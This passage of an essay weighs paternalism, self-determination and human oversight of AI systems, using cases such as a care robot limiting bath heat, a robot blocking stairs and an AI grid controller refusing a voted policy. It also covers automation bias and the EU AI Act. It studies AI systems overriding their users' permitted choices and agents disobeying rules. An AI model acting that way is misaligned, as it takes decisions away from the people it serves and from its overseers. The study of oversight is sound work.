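Defenders of supervision can also appeal to freedom, because someone who drowns at 40 never makes another choice. Suppose supervising systems cut each person's yearly chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. This is a modest assumption, since accidents, including drug overdoses, kill more than 6 in 10,000 Americans a year. The systems would then save one life a year among 10,000 people. If the survivor lives another 40 years and makes ten decisions a day that matter to her, she will make about 146,000 such decisions, or nearly 15 for each of the 10,000 people. The systems would therefore preserve more choices than they remove as long as they block fewer than 15 per person each year.

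This calculation treats everyone's choices as interchangeable, but the survivor's 146,000 decisions do not compensate the mother for losing her bath. The same reasoning could also justify banning mountaineering for people who would prefer a shorter life that includes climbing. Still, the calculation shows that people can favour supervision without ranking safety above freedom.

People also freely choose to restrict themselves. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people might reasonably agree to a law that forces them to wear seat belts, because they know they tend to favour present benefits over future ones. If a well-informed society voted to let machines stop dangerous behaviour, it would be exercising self-determination.

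Mill thought self-binding had a limit. In *On Liberty*, he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would give up all future use of the freedom that justifies letting him choose. Ulysses, by contrast, was tied up only until his crew had passed the Sirens. Self-binding can therefore justify a speed limiter that a driver sets for herself, or a law that expires unless parliament renews it, but not lock-in.

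One person cannot consent to supervision on another's behalf. If a daughter chooses the lukewarm setting when she buys her mother a robot, her mother has not agreed to it. A generation that voted for permanent supervision would mostly be binding people who had not been born. Williamson's robots got their customers to sign agreements that could not be cancelled.

### One person's choices and a people's

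Individuals and peoples can both have self-determination, and one may gain it at the other's expense. When a country bans smoking in bars by a free vote, it exercises self-determination, but smokers lose a little of theirs. Conversely, a machine could block a policy that a country had voted for while letting every citizen travel, marry and bathe as they pleased. Amodei's statement that people should not give up self-determination for safety was mainly about government, so it does little to protect the mother.

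People may also give up collective self-determination willingly. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) reports the worry of commentators Schmidt and Sorota that when democratic institutions falter, citizens may be too quick to welcome rule by algorithm without any means of challenging it. Philosophers disagree about what would make such rule illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes decisions illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights. If so, a transparent algorithm might still be illegitimate if people have a right to govern themselves, since they can understand a decision without having a say in it.

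### Three cases

These positions lead to different conclusions about a speed limiter that drivers can't overrule, a care robot that stops an old man from using the stairs, and a grid controller that refuses to carry out a policy chosen by referendum.

| Position | Speed limiter | Robot at the stairs | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm principle (Mill) | Acceptable if it protects other people enough | Wrong if he understands the danger | May be acceptable, since a blackout harms people who voted against the policy |
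| Soft paternalism (Feinberg) | No objection, since other people are at risk | May hold him back until he understands | May delay the policy until voters know the risk |
| Non-domination (Pettit, Sparrow) | Acceptable while voters can repeal it | Wrong unless he can contest and change the rule | Wrong unless voters can change the controller's limits |
| Optimal freedom (Luck) | Acceptable if the interference is right | Acceptable if the interference is right | Acceptable if the interference is right |
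| Rule by automation (Sparks and Jayaram) | Better than police officers with discretion | Wrong if only the maker controls it | Acceptable if elected bodies control it and citizens can contest it |

The limiter is the easiest case to defend. Drivers in Europe can override the speed assistance in new cars, but suppose a parliament required a version they could not override. Speeding endangers other people, drivers lose little by giving it up, and voters could repeal the law. The driver with a bleeding passenger would still need to be able to exceed the limit. An emergency override that records each use would allow this, much as Mill's register would have let people buy poison while making it harder to misuse. Pettit's theory does rule out a limiter that lets the manufacturer lower the top speed of its cars overnight without anyone's consent, because drivers would be subject to the manufacturer's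 will even if it never used that power.

The old man is 84, and his workshop is upstairs. Suppose he goes up and down the stairs once a day, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious fall each time. His chance of a serious fall within a year is then about 17 percent. He may be thinking of a single trip while the robot's designer is thinking of the year, so he should hear both figures. If he still wants to go, Mill and Feinberg would let him, and the robot could walk behind him. If he has dementia, somebody has to judge whether he understands the danger that day, and a manufacturer that fears lawsuits will be tempted to set the standard too high. He might also ask the robot to block the stairs on nights when he has taken a sleeping pill, and the robot would then be acting at his request, like the alcoholic's friend.

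A defender of the robot could reply that the man's fall would harm other people, because his daughter would have to nurse him and the health service would have to pay for his care. But if such effects count as harm to others, hardly any risk affects only the person who takes it, and the harm principle protects almost nothing. Mill answered that conduct concerns only the person himself if it affects him directly and others only through him.

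Luck's view is less helpful here. He thinks interference has to be worth the loss of freedom, so it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly and right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether avoiding a 17 percent chance of a fall is worth the loss of a workshop, and the man and the robot's designer may disagree about that.

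The referendum case has a real precedent that involved no AI. In November 2017 Munich's citizens voted to close the coal-fired unit of a local power station by the end of 2022. *Prüfung der Umsetzung des Bürgerbegehrens "Raus aus der Steinkohle"* (Buse, Klein and colleagues, 2019), an expert report for the city, explains why the city could not carry out the decision as it stood. German law forbids permanently closing a power station if this would probably endanger the electricity system and no other reasonable measure would help. In May 2019 TenneT, which runs the transmission grid there, told the city's utility to expect such a ban. Grid operators calculated that they would need the unit for 413 hours in the year from April 2022. The city also needed it for heating. Without it, Munich would have been at least 339 megawatts short of heat if its largest remaining plant had failed in extreme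 cold.

The voters still got part of what they wanted. The federal regulator had to approve TenneT's decision, under a law that parliament could amend. A council paper from Landeshauptstadt München (2019), the city government, proposed running the unit at reduced emissions for as long as the grid needed it. Buse and colleagues estimated that this would cut emissions from the utility's Munich plants by 27 percent up to 2035, at an extra cost of 285 million euros. According to Landeshauptstadt München (2023), the council later agreed to switch the unit from coal to gas for the winter of 2024–25. The city said the switch would meet the aims of the vote as far as the grid and the heating network allowed.

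Suppose a country votes to close its last gas-fired power stations, and an AI grid controller refuses to disconnect them. If the remaining plants could not supply enough power on an ordinary day, the refusal would reflect a physical fact that no vote could change. But suppose the controller calculates a 1 in 20 chance of a blackout in a cold winter, and most voters knew this and accepted it. Like the mother with her bath, they have chosen a risk rather than made an error, but their risk also falls on hospital patients and on everyone who voted against the policy.

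That is a good reason to let some institution overrule the majority, as constitutional courts sometimes do. But a court publishes its reasons, and the people can usually amend the constitution. The controller's refusal is compatible with self-determination if voters can find out how it reached the 1 in 20 figure, dispute it, and change the limit. If they can't, the country no longer governs itself on that question, even if the controller is right about the blackout.

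## Whether people can keep the last word

The usual answer to fears like these is that a human will stay in charge. Most major frameworks for governing AI treat human oversight as indispensable, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). If people do keep the last word, the argument that AI could come to control civilisation fails at the lock-in step. But "human oversight" can mean very different things, even when a company promises it honestly.

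### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A human in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine and can intervene. A human in command decides whether and how people use the system, and sets its goals and limits. If software runs a power grid, an engineer in the loop confirms every switching operation, while an engineer on the loop watches a screen and can halt the software. The managers and regulators in command decide which lines the software may switch and when it has to call someone.

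*Resilience Meets Autonomy* matches these roles to tasks. People are too slow to balance a grid within milliseconds, so that has to happen without them. A human on the loop suits steady operation, and a human in command suits crises. Restoring service after a failure needs a human in the loop, because a mistake could do great harm. Under this scheme, the engineer in the opening scenario would have had the last word on her breaker.

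*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a weakness in each human oversight role. People who have to approve too many actions start to approve them without checking, people who only watch stop paying attention, and people who review overall performance are slow to notice harm to individuals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists four things a reviewer needs for real control: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in, and a way to change what happens. A pharmacist who has to review 400 blocked doses in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to open the patient's notes.

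*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes during long tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is, and would let developers relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This advice is sensible, but it also recommends step 3 of the argument, expansion. An agent's record of reliability comes mostly from ordinary days and may not show how it will act on the unusual days when human approval matters most.

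### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigned against autonomous weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Liu and Xu add that there is still no definition everyone accepts. One worry was that a soldier might count as being in control when his whole job was to press a button whenever a light came on.

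Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its test pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A pump that blocks every very high dose has a similar fault. It is usually right, because most such doses are mistakes, but it would also block one that a patient needs.

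The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's flaws but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, even though everyone means well.

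Neither condition requires anybody to approve an action as it happens, so an automatic reactor shutdown could meet both. That is an advantage over counting the humans in the loop. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant people to be designers or legislators instead of users. The bath robot tracks its designer's reasons very well. If the designer understands the robot and answers for it, the bath may be under meaningful human control even though the mother has no control over it. The theory helps us judge whether any human is in control, but we have to decide whose reasons count before we can judge whether it is the right human.

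Tracing is also harder for several systems than for one. In the harbour city, each of the three supervising systems might have had an engineer who understood it and was responsible for it, but nobody understood that together the systems would allow exactly 2,000 new homes.

Later work separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can respond to every reason to brake or merge and still ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues argue that people can best get an AI to respect distant reasons by acting beforehand. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent answers dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each reply, but she can give the agent written rules and values and specify when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. This method can fail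 if she writes bad rules, if the agent misinterprets or disobeys good ones, or if she inspects its work carelessly. It keeps her in control of her own agent, but it would not help someone whose robot follows its manufacturer's rules.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the further problem that the reasons may not favour any one action. Sensible people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether relief from severe pain is worth a 1 in 20 chance of dying. If there is no right answer for a machine to track, somebody has to choose, and the patient has a better claim to do so than the pump's designer.

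### When oversight is only nominal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that prompted them when something happened. The gauges were always right, but the computer sometimes made mistakes. When it missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

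Experts are better at rejecting wrong suggestions from a machine, but they still often fail to. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

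Effort also affects whether people correct AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. If staff can approve a machine's decision with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, they will probably approve more wrong decisions.

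Bengio and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical because some decisions come too fast, human mistakes can compound the machine's, and people tend to trust the machine too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI also erodes the skills it requires, a version of the deskilling that Bainbridge described in 1983.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that prescribe such oversight. He argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because people are reassured that a human is involved. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official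 who approved the decision. Green's cases are decisions about bail, welfare and child protection, where it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the algorithm was wrong. Engineers supervising a power grid get clearer feedback, so his conclusion may be too pessimistic for their work.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off the emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

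Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

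Elish does not think operators always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the software, partly because investigators had established the cause before the press took an interest. Still, a company that expects its operators to take the blame has a reason to keep a human in the loop even if that person can't prevent accidents, and this nominal oversight makes it harder to see who is in control.

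### What a human can still catch

A human checker who makes more mistakes than a machine can still be useful if she makes different ones. Suppose the machine misses 1 danger in 100 and she misses 1 in 5. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1 in 500. But if automation bias leads her to accept the machine's verdict nine times out of ten without looking, they miss about 1 in 109, which is barely better than the machine alone.

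The most famous human check on an automated warning took place on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The alarm had in fact been caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds.

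Petrov had what a human reviewer needs: evidence that did not come from the satellites, a few minutes to think, authority to judge the alarm, and superiors who would act on his report. Most human checkers lack at least one of these. He also knew how a nuclear war would probably start, and nobody had built that knowledge into the software.

Petrov's case proves less than people often claim. He could not launch missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm themselves. He later said that he had been about 50 percent sure that the alarm was false. We also remember him because he was right. Operators at Three Mile Island wrongly overruled a machine.

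Human checks could matter more as AI spreads, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this point to argue against treating AI systems like employees, whose mistakes are less correlated. If a model misreads the same kind of scan in a thousand hospitals, a few radiologists who don't defer to it may be the only people who notice.

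A person who checks a machine's decisions also overturns some correct ones, and this matters more as the machine improves. Suppose a hospital's pumps block 10,000 doses a year, and a pharmacist who reviews them releases 70 percent of the wrongly blocked doses and 5 percent of the correctly blocked ones. If half the blocks are wrong, she releases 3,500 doses that patients need and 250 dangerous ones. If only 2 percent are wrong, she releases 140 needed doses and 490 dangerous ones. Her accuracy has not changed, but her reviews now do more harm than good unless withholding a needed dose is at least 3.5 times as bad as giving a dangerous one.

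People who defend the human check only because it prevents errors will have to give it up if machines get good enough. The case for letting people choose their own risks doesn't depend on the machine's error rate, but it supports giving the final decision to the patient rather than the pharmacist, because the patient bears the risk.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed legal duty of this kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or similar means. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, including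 safety components in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 will do little for the people in the opening scenario. It gives the power to overrule the system to whoever oversees it, usually an employee of the organisation that runs it, not to the person the machine refuses. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it doesn't cover a pump with a fixed dose limit. Awareness of automation bias is probably weak protection too, since the most experienced radiologists presumably knew that AI makes mistakes but followed wrong suggestions more than half the time.

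American aviation law is much more explicit, making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks. This legal authority does not guarantee physical control, since the flight computers on an Airbus limit what the pilot can do with the stick. Elish objects that regulators and manufacturers have divided control between people and machines but left the responsibility with the pilot.

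Industrial plants are mostly covered by advice rather than law. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners warned against letting language models make safety decisions, and urged plant operators to keep humans in the loop and make sure that a failed AI component would not halt essential operations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that the White House's recent AI policy framework and several American state laws also rely on human review, but doubts that a reviewer is enough to keep anyone accountable.

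### Stronger measures and what they cost

Six other measures would give people more than a nominal last word. Each protects a different part of control, as defined by the four tests.

| Measure | Test of control it protects | What it might do for the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Who can overrule a decision | She has a hot bath tonight |
| Publicly set failure sets | Who sets the limits | She can find out who chose the limit, and why |
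| Appeal against refusals | Who can overrule a decision, though slowly | She has hot baths from next month |
| Expiry dates on authority | Who can change the system | The limit lapses unless somebody renews it |
| Regular manual operation | Who could manage without it | A carer still knows how to bathe her safely |
| Independent suppliers | Who could manage without it | She buys a different robot |

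A manual override lets a person go ahead when the machine refuses. It should be physically easy to operate. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator whose automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them, and the more they and the automation steered against each other, the less they felt that the car understood them. The sample was small and young, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

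People soon override a system out of habit if doing so is too easy. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety alerts on their computers, often because the alerts were trivial. A good override might therefore require a deliberate act, such as breaking a seal, and create a record that somebody reads.

An override will also lead to deaths. Suppose cars stop 10,000 drivers a year at flooded roads, and 50 of them would otherwise have drowned. If one driver in five uses the override, and these drivers judge water no better than the rest, 10 people will die each year. If they are mostly locals who know the road and face a fifth of the usual risk, 2 will die. Either way, 2,000 people a year get to decide for themselves. The deaths may be acceptable if the only people who die are those who chose to drive on, but they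 are harder to accept if they include children in the back seat.

The engineer at the breaker would be risking other people's electricity and safety, and a train driver who could cancel the brakes at a red signal would be risking the passengers' lives. An immediate override makes most sense where the person using it faces most of the danger and has time to think. People can keep control of trains and reactors more slowly, by setting the limits and changing them when they are wrong.

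One slower way is for a public body to write the failure set. England has done this for baths since 2010, when its building regulations began requiring new homes to have a valve that keeps the water supplied to the bath at or below 48°C. Residents should not be able to alter the valve easily, but 48°C is hot enough for nearly everybody, and anyone can read the rule and lobby against it. A company's lawyers could have set the bath robot's 38°C limit without anyone else knowing.

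Green wants something similar for government algorithms. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before starting. The drawbacks are delay and uniformity. A legislature could debate only the few settings that matter most. Public officials also fear blame for accidents, and might choose limits as strict as a manufacturer's. The public also cannot debate limits it has never heard of, and companies volunteer little about AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks, and that almost none of the 100 mentioned the concentration of power.

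Appeals are useless to a driver in a hurry, but they suit recurring refusals. They also put needless refusals on record. A thousand complaints about lukewarm baths would give the manufacturer its first reason to raise the temperature limit. Someone has to pay staff to hear appeals, though, and those who most need to appeal may be too old or ill to do it. The law also has a gap, because the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of many important decisions that rely on high-risk AI but exempts the systems that run critical infrastructure.

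An expiry date makes a machine's authority lapse unless people vote to renew it, so those who want to keep the machine in charge have to make the case for it. Experience with emergency powers is mixed. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date. Five years later it made 14 of them permanent, but it let the last ones lapse in 2020. Renewal can easily become routine, especially if nobody has an alternative ready. An expiry date is credible only if there is another way to run the service. A country that depended on an AI grid controller, for example, could not let the controller's authority lapse without another way to run the grid.

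People can keep that other way available by regularly running the equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. This might have taken longer if the grid had been more automated and fewer people had known the equipment.

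Managers can calculate the harm from having staff practise without AI. Going by the Swedish breast screening trial, a hospital that read one scan in ten without AI, to keep its radiologists in practice, would miss about 7 more cancers at screening for every 1,000 women with breast cancer. Some of the women whose cancers were missed might die as a result. Practising on simulators or old scans with known answers would be safer, and Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff have come to trust AI too much. But a radiologist who knows she is being tested may be more careful than usual.

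Independent suppliers let people leave a system they can't change. They also limit the damage when one model fails. But two companies have to develop, test and maintain what one could have provided more cheaply, and each has less data for learning about rare accidents. Suppliers that share an AI model or an insurer may also refuse the same things. The mother can buy another robot if she can afford one, but the harbour district has no second grid. For services like that, people would have to rely on the other five measures.
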